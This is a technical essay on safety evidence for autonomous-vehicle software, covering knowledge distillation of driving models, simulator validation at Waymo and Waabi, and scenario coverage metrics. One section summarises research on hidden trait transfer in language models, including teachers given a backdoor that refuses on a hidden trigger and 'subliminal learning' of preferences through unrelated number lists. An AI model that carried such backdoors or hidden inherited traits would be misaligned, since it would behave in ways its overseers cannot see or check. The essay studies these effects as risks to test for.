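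The usual remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on situations that its own driving leads to. In *OPTED* (2026), the student drives in a simulator, and a frozen teacher provides a better plan for each state the student reaches. The student trains on the most recent of these plans, then drives again to collect new ones. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that a teacher's targets are most useful on states the student has reached itself.

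Errors can also compound within a single plan. A planner built on a language model generates its path one coordinate at a time, so a slightly wrong first coordinate can shift all the others. To address this, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) fills half of each training batch with sequences the student generated.

On-policy training still relies on the teacher producing the right action when the car is ten centimetres from the kerb. A teacher trained only on driving without mistakes may produce poor actions there. For a safety case, the developer should therefore compare the two models on states that the student reaches and check that the teacher's actions there are correct.

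### Students that don't match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues tested whether students copy their teachers. They set *α* to 0 so that each student learned only from its teacher. They then measured agreement, the share of test images for which a student and its teacher predict the same class.

Agreement between student and teacher passed 99% with handwritten digits and a small network. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, the best result was 86%, from a student that copied a group of five networks. Students with exactly the same design as their teacher also fell short, so a difference in size wasn't the reason. In one such test, the student agreed with its teacher on only 83.3% of its training images, even after 5,000 passes through them.

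Stanton and colleagues traced the student's disagreement with its teacher to the training process, which finds a different solution from the teacher's. Agreement jumped to nearly 100% when they started the student from a mixture of 37.5% of the teacher's trained weights and 62.5% random weights, but not when the teacher's share was 25%. Starting from the teacher's initial, untrained weights did not raise agreement (77.1%, against 77.2% from a random start).

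One of their controls would be useful in a safety case. They trained some students to copy a different, independent teacher, and these students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did. Two good models will agree on most easy images whether or not one taught the other. An agreement rate therefore needs a baseline before it counts as evidence that distillation worked.

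Later work has mostly confirmed the gap. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) varied the amount of training data and never reached 100% agreement between student and teacher, although students that agreed more tended to gain more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between agreement and performance, and on two arithmetic benchmarks the students that agreed more did worse.

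*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also found that language-model students matched their teachers less closely as the teachers improved, until further gains in the teacher stopped helping the student. If this also holds for driving, a developer that upgrades its teacher can't assume that the student has improved.

A mismatch can be good, because a student has to behave differently from its teacher to outperform it, as several students do. But evidence about the teacher doesn't cover the situations where the student behaves differently, and the developer doesn't know which situations those are.

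### The rare cases

An average can also hide uneven losses. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, and quantisation. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, and tested whether each class had gained or lost accuracy relative to the average.

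| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | — |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% of weights removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 76.46% | 119 |

Removing half the weights reduced average accuracy by less than one percentage point but significantly changed accuracy on 170 classes. At the 5% significance level used, chance alone would produce about 50 such classes. The excess is still large, and the losses were more concentrated than the gains.

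Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images on which the pruned and unpruned networks usually chose different classes. Even the unpruned networks classified only 39.81% of a sample of these images correctly, and people judged that 20% of them had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. So some of what the pruned networks "forgot" was probably unreliable to begin with. The rest included unusual examples and classes that are easy to confuse, which a car also has to handle.

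Distillation, like pruning, affects classes unevenly. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) applied a similar test to distilled students and found significant changes in up to 41% of classes. In one ImageNet experiment, distillation at a temperature of 5 raised a small model's accuracy from 78.68% to 79.51%. Compared with the same model trained without a teacher, 215 classes changed relative to the average. Some of these classes improved, so the count measures how much distillation redistributed errors rather than how much harm it did.

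The teacher may itself be weak on rare classes. *SiNGER* (2025) found that a large image model trained on photos of plants and animals was least certain about the rarest classes, and that its students inherited this uncertainty. Some students did worse on those classes than a small model trained without a teacher.

A driving test set might contain one million scenes, ten of which show a person lying in the road. If the teacher stops in all ten and the student stops in none, the student's average agreement with the teacher falls by 10/1,000,000, or 0.001 percentage points. If the two models agree on about 99% of scenes, random sampling error is about 0.01 percentage points, ten times as large, so the average can't reveal the failure. Measuring agreement separately for this class of scenes would reveal it, because agreement there is 0%.

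Passing all ten scenes would have been weak evidence of a low failure rate, because a student that fails 26% of such scenes still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing ten in a row. Supporting a claimed failure rate below 0.1% requires 3,000 such scenes. Since they occur about ten times per million, a developer collecting scenes at random would need 300 million, so in practice it has to search for the rare scenes or stage them.

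The same arithmetic applies in training, because the developer minimises the average loss. The student's errors on these scenes hardly raise that average, so training does little to correct them unless the developer gives the scenes extra weight.

### Mistakes and habits that pass to the student

Students also learn things nobody intended, including their teachers' mistakes. The clearest evidence on mistakes comes from particle physics. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) distilled models that classify sprays of particles from collisions and compared each distilled student with the same student trained without a teacher. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, the distilled version repeated more of the teacher's mistakes. Distillation helped overall because the teacher was usually right, but it did harm where the student would have done better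 alone.

Broader tendencies can also pass from teacher to student. In *Imprinting* (2026), researchers made some teachers more willing to accept harm and others less willing, then distilled them into students on unrelated tasks. With teachers built on the Qwen3-32B language model, all three students shifted in their teacher's direction. With Mistral teachers, the effect was weaker and depended on the pairing of teacher and student.

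Rare, conditional behaviour transfers less reliably. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a backdoor, which made them refuse to answer when the prompt contained a hidden trigger. Students trained on the teacher's text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on its probabilities could inherit much more. Losing a backdoor is good, but a student might also lose rare behaviour that it needs, such as stopping for a school bus with flashing lights, if few training scenes contain such a bus.

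Alex Cloud and colleagues reported **subliminal learning** in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A language model is told "You love owls" and continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, this student model often names the owl.

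Cloud and colleagues concluded that this works only if the teacher and the student start from the same base model. Their explanation is that, under suitable conditions, learning any of the teacher's outputs, even numbers unrelated to owls, moves a student with the same starting weights in the direction the teacher moved. There is no reason to expect the same change in a student that started with different weights.

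Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adding a small set of new weights to a model and leaving the original ones unchanged. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA add-on, but 3% of the time when they trained all its weights. With far more data, though, training all the weights also passed on the preference, so "artifact" is too strong.

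The condition about base models has also become less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small language models on number lists from teacher models that differed from the students in controlled ways. They counted the runs in which a student showed a stronger preference for the teacher's preferred animal than every control student did.

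| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same design and data order, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Same design, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

A student model can inherit traits from a teacher's unrelated answers without sharing its base model, but the effect was usually tiny in such cases. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points after training on unrelated answers from a teacher with the same base model. A student from a different model family showed no effect, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

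Tang and colleagues got a different result when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its number lists. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage in the controlled comparisons. Much of this transfer came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, which were available to the student even though the text contained no animals. A developer that cleans the training scenes but distils from the teacher's full probabilities also leaves the information in those probabilities unfiltered.

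Waymo's foundation model and its Driver student share a layout, but that doesn't show that they meet the original condition of starting from the same weights. In Tang and colleagues' number-list tests, very little passed from teacher to student when the two shared a layout but started from entirely different weights. Waymo has not published which weights its students start from. A student made by pruning its teacher is more likely to meet the condition.

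None of these experiments involved driving, so they don't show that habits such as following too closely pass between driving models. They do give a developer a reason to test for inherited habits, even after removing every example of them from the training data.

### Distilled driving models

Many driving studies use open-loop tests, which compare the model's planned path with a recorded one. The car never follows the plan, so errors can't compound. *Orion-Lite* (Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman, 2026) points out that an earlier distillation study, DiMA, used only open-loop tests, and that another, VERDI, mainly compared its student with older systems rather than with its own teacher.

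Recent studies do better by using Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. It is closed-loop, so the car follows its own plans and the traffic reacts. The driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, reduced for collisions and other violations.

Gu and colleagues started from ORION, a driving model that contains a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the language model with a network of 0.1 billion parameters, which they trained on recorded paths and ORION's internal features. In closed-loop tests, the student scored 80.6, higher than the teacher's 77.7. Its average path error in open-loop tests was worse, at 0.79 metres against 0.68, so the open-loop result wrongly suggested that the teacher drove better.

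It is less clear how much of this came from distillation. Without the teacher's features, the student scored 73.9 in one of the paper's comparisons and 77.4 in another that seems to use the same set-up. The student also kept ORION's vision network unchanged. With a frozen generic vision network instead, it scored only 54.3. Much of the student's ability therefore came from weights it inherited directly.

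*RT-VLA* replaced the vision network as well. Its student scored 85.19, compared with 85.07 for the teacher, SimLingo. When driving without producing language, the student took 34 milliseconds per frame, compared with the teacher's 1,544. Without distillation, the same student scored only 34.05. But a simpler version of SimLingo without language scored 85.94 at 41 milliseconds per frame, so most of the speedup didn't require a student.

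In *WPT* (2025), the student performed worse than its teacher, which was trained with a world model that predicts what would follow from each possible path. In open-loop tests, the student's collision rate was 0.24%, compared with 0.11% for the teacher and 1.06% for a similar small model without distillation or the teacher's reward model. The gap between student and teacher was larger in closed-loop tests.

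Bench2Drive also scores five abilities separately. The table gives the success rates for Orion-Lite and WPT, along with an older planner, TCP, that Gu and colleagues list with and without distillation:

| Ability | ORION teacher | Orion-Lite student | WPT teacher | WPT student | TCP, no distillation | TCP, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 25.0% | 28.8% | 47.5% | 30.0% | 17.1% | 8.9% |
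| Overtaking | 71.1% | 75.6% | 73.3% | 55.6% | 6.7% | 24.3% |
| Emergency braking | 78.3% | 78.3% | 65.0% | 63.3% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Giving way | 30.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Traffic signs | 69.2% | 70.0% | 53.2% | 47.4% | 28.7% | 46.3% |
| Mean | 54.7% | 60.5% | 57.8% | 49.3% | 28.5% | 34.2% |

WPT's student brakes in emergencies almost as well as its teacher but is much worse than its teacher at merging and overtaking. In TCP, distillation raised the mean score by almost six points but cut the merging score by about half, so a reviewer who looked only at the mean would have approved the change.

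The scores for the five abilities are still very coarse. Every score for giving way that Gu and colleagues list is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten routes. Orion-Lite's 20-point gain in giving way would then mean passing about two more routes. None of these models is safe enough to drive on a real road. ORION fails almost half of the routes, so matching it is a low standard.

### Tests for a safety case

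Suppose a teacher model gets 200 of 10,000 scenes wrong. Student A gets the same 200 wrong, while student B gets those right but fails on 200 others. All three models score 98%, but student A has inherited all the teacher's mistakes and student B has lost some of the teacher's abilities. Fixing student A requires a better teacher, while fixing student B requires better distillation.

A safety case for a distilled student therefore needs three kinds of comparison, on scenes that neither model trained on and on states that the student reaches by itself:

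- Agreement by scenario class, with the number of scenes in each class and a baseline from a student with a different teacher.
- Cases where the teacher is wrong, with the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. A copy of the student trained without the teacher shows how many of those it would have made anyway.
- Cases where the student departs from a correct teacher, sorted by how much harm the departure could cause.

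Agreement between student and teacher needs a definition that suits driving. Two paths half a metre apart may be equally safe on an empty road, but one of them may be unsafe near a cyclist. It makes more sense to compare decisions, such as whether the car yields, and safety margins, such as the closest distance to another road user. The developer also needs a way to determine which model was right without relying on the teacher.

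Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, proposes that developers publish a "Distillation Loss Statement". It would name the abilities that matter for the intended use, report which ones the student lost, and explain why the remaining losses are acceptable. Developers already have to provide similar evidence in a safety case for any other change to the car. Wang concedes that many abilities are hard to measure and that a student shouldn't keep all of its teacher's behaviors.

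Waymo's posts and safety-case papers and NVIDIA's model cards for Alpamayo contain none of the three comparisons, though the companies may have run them internally. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of models that detect objects around the car, reports that a student with 25 million parameters scored 4.7% higher overall when it learned from a teacher before training on human labels. This is useful evidence that distillation helps, but a student could score higher overall and still get worse at detecting people lying in the road. The closest public match is an academic breakdown of Bench2Drive results by ability, which compares success rates in five broad groups but doesn't show whether the teacher and the student fail on the same routes.

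## Testing in simulation

A developer has to let a student drive to find out what it does in the states it reaches by itself. Doing this on public roads could put people at risk, and the worst situations are too rare to wait for, so much of this testing happens in simulation. The safety case then depends on the simulator as well as the student.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, and describes two ways these differences can make test results misleading. If the simulated world is easier to drive in than the real one, the car passes when it should fail, which creates false confidence. If a flaw in the simulator makes the car fail, engineers may spend weeks fixing a fault that doesn't exist.

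### One cut-in, three kinds of simulation

Suppose a Waymo car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with another car 20 metres behind it. A third car cuts in from the next lane. In the recording, the Waymo car held its speed, the third car accelerated away and nothing happened. A new, more cautious software release would have braked at 4 metres per second squared until it stopped.

The simplest way to test the new release is log replay, in which all other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the new release brakes at 4 m/s² from 15 metres per second, a car recorded following 20 metres behind at a steady 15 metres per second doesn't slow down. The gap shrinks by ½ × 4 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, so the two cars collide after 3.2 seconds. This crash is a false alarm, because a real driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would have stopped five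 metres short.

Replay can also hide a crash. Suppose another release speeds up and closes in on the third car. In the replay, that car accelerates away as it did in the log. A real driver who saw the Waymo car approaching in the mirror might have braked, and the Waymo car might have hit them. Log replay is only reliable while the tested car drives roughly as it did in the log.

In closed-loop simulation, the other traffic reacts. It can follow simple rules, such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes how IDM moves each car along the centre of its lane and sets its acceleration from its speed and the distance to the car in front. An IDM car would brake behind the stopped Waymo car but never swerve around it. Other simulators use traffic models trained on recorded human driving, which can produce more humanlike driving.

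The simulated sensor data also has to change once the tested car leaves the recorded path, because its cameras and lidar would have recorded something else. A simulator can skip this step and give the planner a list of objects, but then the test can't reveal when the car would fail to see a pedestrian. It can also rebuild the recorded scene in 3D and render it from the car's new position, which works best close to the original route. Or it can use a world model, a learned model that generates what the sensors would record after each action the car takes.

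### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates both camera images and lidar data. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, and trained it further to produce the lidar data. Because Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, the World Model can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

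Engineers can control a scene in three ways. In the cut-in example, they could change the driving inputs to see what happens if the Waymo car brakes, change the layout so that the third car cuts in later, or type a prompt to add rain. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with camera and lidar data.

The announcement supports its claim of realism with example videos and interactive lidar views. It gives no measurements of how closely the generated data match real sensor data, or whether the Driver behaves the same way in both. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* reports that Waymo cites internal benchmarks for its claim of unmatched realism, but gives no figures from them. A direct check may be impossible for the rarest scenes, such as an elephant blocking the road, because Waymo presumably has no real lidar recordings of them.

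Waymo also has a more efficient variant for long and large-scale simulations. If Waymo distilled this variant, as it does its other Simulator student models, the variant needs its own tests of realism.

Realistic-looking simulated video is weak evidence that a driving model will react to it as it would to real footage. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used a formula to add fog to images from the CARLA simulator. The result looked fairly similar to CARLA's own fog, but their small steering networks reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's.

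Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, found a similar mismatch in two driving world models, Vista and Epona. The one with the better video quality was worse at following the driving actions it received. They argue that world models learn mostly from recordings of ordinary human driving, so they have little basis for predicting what follows an action people rarely take. Tests of a new release depend on exactly those predictions. They propose five levels of evidence:

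| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated world looks coherent and stable |
| L1 | Different driving actions lead to different outcomes |
| L2 | The world reacts realistically within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator rejects anything outside them |
| L3 | The developer can tell whether the simulator or the driving model caused a failure |
| L4 | Results in simulation predict results on the road |

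Oefinger and colleagues would accept a simulated result as safety evidence only at L4. Of their five levels, they have tested only the lower ones, and they leave open whether the five are sufficient. The levels are still useful for assessing company claims. Waymo's announcement, for example, includes no measurements for any of them.

### Waabi's 99.7%

*Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025), by the founder of the driverless truck developer Waabi, reports a realism score of 99.7% for the company's simulator, Waabi World. This measurement bears directly on L4.

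Waabi first records a real drive. It then builds a digital twin of the scene, including the other road users, the weather, the light and the road surface, and starts the simulator from it. The same software release drives the simulated truck, usually for tens of seconds, while the other traffic reacts. Waabi compares the two paths and calculates:

Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

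Comparing the paths of the real and simulated trucks is better than comparing overall statistics, such as how often each truck brakes hard. Urtasun points out that these statistics could match even if the real truck brakes for pieces of tyre on a highway and the simulated truck brakes for pedestrians who aren't there. Comparing paths also tests the whole system at once, because errors in simulating the sensors, the computer's delays or the gearbox can all make the paths diverge.

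The score is hard to interpret, though, because Urtasun doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance driven, a truck travelling at 30 metres per second for ten seconds would have an error of 0.9 metres, which is 0.3% of 300 metres. An error of that size hardly matters along the lane, but sideways it could put a 2.6-metre-wide truck over the line of a 3.7-metre lane.

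The average could also hide a bad mismatch. If 99 paired tests matched perfectly and one diverged by 30%, the score would still be 99.7%. Urtasun doesn't give the number of tests or the lowest score. The five examples, which score between 99.0% and 99.8%, are all lane changes or responses to merging traffic. They are good evidence that Waabi World reproduces routine highway driving, but little evidence that it reproduces emergencies. To show that, Waabi would need to compare simulated emergencies with real ones.

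Wayve makes a similar claim for its world model, GAIA-3. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, early studies found that results from its simulated tests closely match results on the road.

### Testing against an attentive driver

Collision avoidance testing, one of Waymo's twelve release criteria, compares the car with NIEON, a model of a human driver who is "non-impaired" with "eyes on the conflict". All real drivers sometimes look away, so nobody drives like NIEON all the time.

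*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains the method. NIEON's response time is *b* + *mr*, where *r* is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, and *b* and *m* come from data on human drivers. Waymo then simulates NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever gives the best outcome. This choice makes the test stricter, because a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcomes.

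Waymo can also adjust the strictness by changing *b*. It uses a smaller value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the car has to match a driver who reacts faster. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 1.5 metres in each tenth of a second.

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Most of its scenarios use sensor data recorded on a test track, and Waymo simulates the sensors when a scene is too dangerous or impractical to stage. It sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the car had to have no more collisions than NIEON and no more events likely to cause serious injury. The car passed, but Kusano and colleagues give no scores for the groups. According to Favarò and colleagues, the minimum score varied between groups by 2025.

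Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its simulated car in the place of each driver in turn, which gave 91 simulations. In 52 of them, the car replaced the driver who started the conflict, and Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that it avoided every crash, for instance by not running a red light. In the other 39, the car replaced the driver who had to respond. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the car prevented 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe.

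A follow-up study added NIEON. Waymo did this work in 2022, and SAE published it in April 2026 as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. It covers the 16 cases in which the simulated car still got into a conflict:

| | Waymo Driver | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

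The difference in crashes prevented is only two cases, the crashes all come from one suburb, and the software is now at least four years old. The sample also contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't include one that only a Waymo car would cause, such as by mistaking a painted figure for a person.

NIEON is also limited because, as Scanlon and colleagues explain, it starts each conflict at the speed and position of the car under test. It therefore compares reactions, but not whether a careful person would have slowed down earlier. This matters for a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary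 School* reports that Waymo also said its peer-reviewed model of an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

That description fits NIEON. If Waymo used NIEON, the comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been going 17 mph outside a school at drop-off time. The car probably braked faster than a person could, but a careful parent might have been driving more slowly.

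In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a newer model developed with TU Delft that is meant to cover this earlier stage. ReD continually updates its predictions of what other road users will do, chooses between braking and swerving, and can slow down before a conflict begins. It runs without human annotation, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios. The underlying research, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), tested the approach in three scenarios. The announcement gives no results comparing the Waymo Driver with ReD, so the older NIEON studies remain the most detailed public evidence.

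### Crashes that would have happened

Waymo also uses simulation to calculate part of its predicted collision rate. When a safety driver takes over during a test, Waymo simulates the next few seconds without the takeover to see whether the car would have crashed.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo simulates what would have happened without a takeover. Waymo runs the same software from the moment of the takeover and checks whether the car's simulated path overlaps anyone's recorded path. If it does, Waymo replaces that person's recorded movement with a model of how a human would react, because the recorded movement, like that of the following car in the cut-in, doesn't respond to what the simulated car does. Engineers then rate the severity of any contact that remains.

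The predicted rate can be written as:

Predicted rate = (*C* + Σ *pᵢ*) / *M*

*C* is the number of actual contacts, *pᵢ* is the chance that takeover *i* would have ended in a contact, and *M* is the number of miles. In the 2020 paper, each *pᵢ* was 0 or 1 because the model produced a single human reaction for each situation. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact.

Over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, almost all with a safety driver, Waymo counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Together they come to about 7.6 per million miles, compared with 2.9 for the actual contacts alone. Five of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag did or would have gone off, were simulated. Leaving out the simulated events would have made the car look much safer than it was, but including them makes the result depend on how quickly the simulated people react.

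The current criterion is similar. Favarò and colleagues describe a rate that combines observed and simulated collisions and near-collisions from tests and past operations, and Waymo breaks this rate down by severity. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes simulated deployments, in which Waymo estimates collision rates this way before a release.

### How to validate a simulator

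A developer needs evidence that its simulator is accurate enough for its purpose. Finding software bugs requires less accuracy than predicting a crash rate. The developer has to check the inputs, such as the simulated car's braking power and the simulated people's reaction times, and then compare the results with reality.

Waymo repeats about 70 of its collision avoidance scenarios on a test track before each new driverless launch, with the same software. According to Kusano and colleagues, the simulator has to meet two conditions:

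- It must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests do.
- In most scenarios, the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, so that it has less room to stop.

These conditions are meant to make the simulator's errors overstate risk rather than understate it. The first compares totals, however, so it could hold even if the collisions on the track and in the simulator happened in different scenarios. The track tests also use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, because the car has to be able to hit them safely. They leave out conflicts with other vehicles, which made up 52% of the scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix.

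Waymo also tries to simulate the delays of the car's onboard computer. It sets each software module's running time to the 95th percentile measured in real cars. This is important for a distilled student because a correct decision is useless if it comes too late. When Waymo repeated the whole evaluation about ten times, the scores for the groups rarely changed by more than 1.5%. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but it could still be making the same error every time.

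Paired tests can help to quantify the remaining uncertainty. *Sim2Val* (2025) matched real driving events, such as stops and intersections, with simulated versions, then used many more simulated events to sharpen the estimate for the road. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

Estimate = *F* + *β* (*G*all − *G*pairs)

*F* is the average real result, *G*pairs is the average simulated result for the same events, *G*all is the average over the larger simulated set, and *β* is a weight. If the simulator is always too optimistic by the same amount, the error cancels out. With enough simulated events, the variance falls to 1 − *ρ*² times its original value, where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the variance, equivalent to collecting 2.8 times as many real events. The method has little data for serious crashes because there are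 hardly any real events to pair with simulated ones.

The EU's 2022 type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles require a credibility assessment when a manufacturer uses simulation as evidence, and UN guidelines call for one too. The manufacturer has to examine what the simulator can do, how accurate and technically sound it is, how well the staff use it, and whether it suits the purpose.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises five approaches to credibility for relying mainly on what developers report about themselves and for assessing models individually, although a driving simulator combines many. Good models of the tyres, the lidar and the traffic can still form a bad simulator. Research often has the same gap, as only 61 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed used more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor data and driving behaviour.

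### When the better release loses

If simulated traffic behaves unrealistically, the less safe of two releases can look safer. In the cut-in example, a release that brakes to a stop from 15 metres per second gets hit if the driver 20 metres behind takes longer than 1.33 seconds to react. If all simulated drivers react in one second, this release avoids every crash, while one that slows gently sometimes comes too close to the car in front. If many real drivers take 1.5 seconds, the hard-braking release could cause more crashes on the road than the gentle one.

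Waymo's collision avoidance test would not detect this by itself, because its collision count leaves out impacts to the rear of the Waymo car and the test doesn't estimate later conflicts that the car's own evasive action causes. Waymo has to use other criteria, such as the predicted collision rate, to find these impacts and conflicts.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, show a reversal with two academic planners. PDM-Closed follows rules, and Diffusion-Planner learned from recorded driving. They ran both in the same scenarios, first with IDM traffic and then with a learned traffic model:

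| Scenarios | Traffic | PDM-Closed | Diffusion-Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | IDM | 91.64 | 83.21 |
| Random | Learned | 90.62 | 88.46 |
| Hard | IDM | 75.19 | 68.83 |
| Hard | Learned | 67.33 | 75.70 |

In the random scenarios, the rule-based planner won with both kinds of traffic, but in the hard ones the winner depended on the traffic. Peng and colleagues argue that the learned traffic is more realistic, and several of their measurements support this. But they tested the planners only in simulation, so we don't know which would do better on the road. A learned traffic model might also favour a planner that learned from similar data.

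Kusano and colleagues describe a milder case at Waymo. A new release braked earlier and harder for pedestrians, whereas the previous release had slowed slightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated contacts in one group of scenarios. Engineers investigated, judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the release still met its target against NIEON. They were probably right, but the case shows that a simulated score needs interpretation, and that the people interpreting it may want the release to pass.

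A biased simulator can still rank systems correctly. In *DREAM* (2026), a study of robot arms, simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, but the three control systems ranked in the same order as in reality. In one case the simulated and real rates matched, so the error varied, but not by enough to change the order. A developer comparing two releases that drive in different styles should therefore check that the simulator's error differs between them by less than their scores do.

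### Simulation as the main evidence

The case for relying mainly on simulation is strong. Urtasun puts the human rate at about one fatal crash every 100 million miles, which is far too low for road tests to measure. A simulator can test two releases on exactly the same cut-in, vary it a thousand times, and repeat the tests after the next software change. Waymo aims to finish its collision avoidance evaluation within several weeks of choosing a candidate release, which would be impossible if it had to stage every scenario on a track.

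The main objection is that a simulator can only reveal problems its makers can generate. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety quoted by Axios, says that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. He also asks where the ground truth is when AI systems generate tests for other AI systems. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls it "the ultimate in hubris" to both build and validate world models with simulated data.

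This objection is weaker when the simulated scenes come from real crashes and test drives, because then the makers don't have to imagine the hazard. It still applies to everything the simulator adds. If every simulated pedestrian in dark clothing shows up clearly on lidar, a million simulated night crossings won't reveal that real pedestrians in dark clothing sometimes don't. Waymo accepts part of the point in its August 2026 post, warning that simulations may "unconsciously smooth over" new situations.

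Simulation can be the main evidence that a software release handles known kinds of traffic conflicts at least as well as the previous release, provided that someone has checked the simulator against similar real conflicts. It is much weaker evidence for an overall crash rate, because that also depends on situations nobody has thought to simulate.

Mathematical proof can close the gap between neighbouring tests, which is one of the smaller gaps. Ghalan and colleagues took small student networks that steer a car in CARLA and calculated how far the steering could drift at every fog strength between clear and full. For one network, testing only clear and full fog would have missed a worse result in between. The method worked for networks with up to about 100,000 neurons that controlled only steering, at 20 mph. The fog images also came from CARLA, so any error in how it simulates fog would carry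 over into the proof.

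## Measuring which driving situations have been covered

Larger gaps appear when testing leaves out a whole kind of situation. Scenario coverage, the share of possible situations that testing has sampled, should reveal those gaps. A count of simulated miles can't, because a simulator could run a billion miles on an empty highway without producing a left turn. For this reason, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, want coverage to be a percentage that can reach 100%, whereas miles have no maximum.

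### Four kinds of coverage

A percentage requires a list of things to cover. Developers can draw up four different lists, and a full score on one says little about the others:

| Kind of coverage | Example with cars that cut in | What a full score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Cut-ins in rain, at night and on bridges | Rain and night together |
| Scenario types | At least one cut-in, one left turn and so on | Sudden cut-ins, if every test was gentle |
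| Parameter values within a type | Cut-ins at 5, 10 and 20 metres | A worse result at 7 metres |
| Known failures | The cut-in that led to last year's crash | Failures that nobody has recorded |

**ODD.** De Gelder and colleagues attach tags to recorded scenarios, and suggest taking the tags from ISO 34504, a standard list that matches the ISO format for describing an ODD. They then count how often each tag appears with each scenario type:

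Coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *N*) / (*n* × number of tags × number of types)

*N* is the number of scenarios with a given combination of tag and type, *n* is the number of examples the developer wants of each combination, and the sum runs over all combinations. De Gelder and colleagues found over 200,000 scenarios of ten types in drone recordings of German motorways. With 18 tags, coverage was 100% for *n* = 10 and fell for larger *n*.

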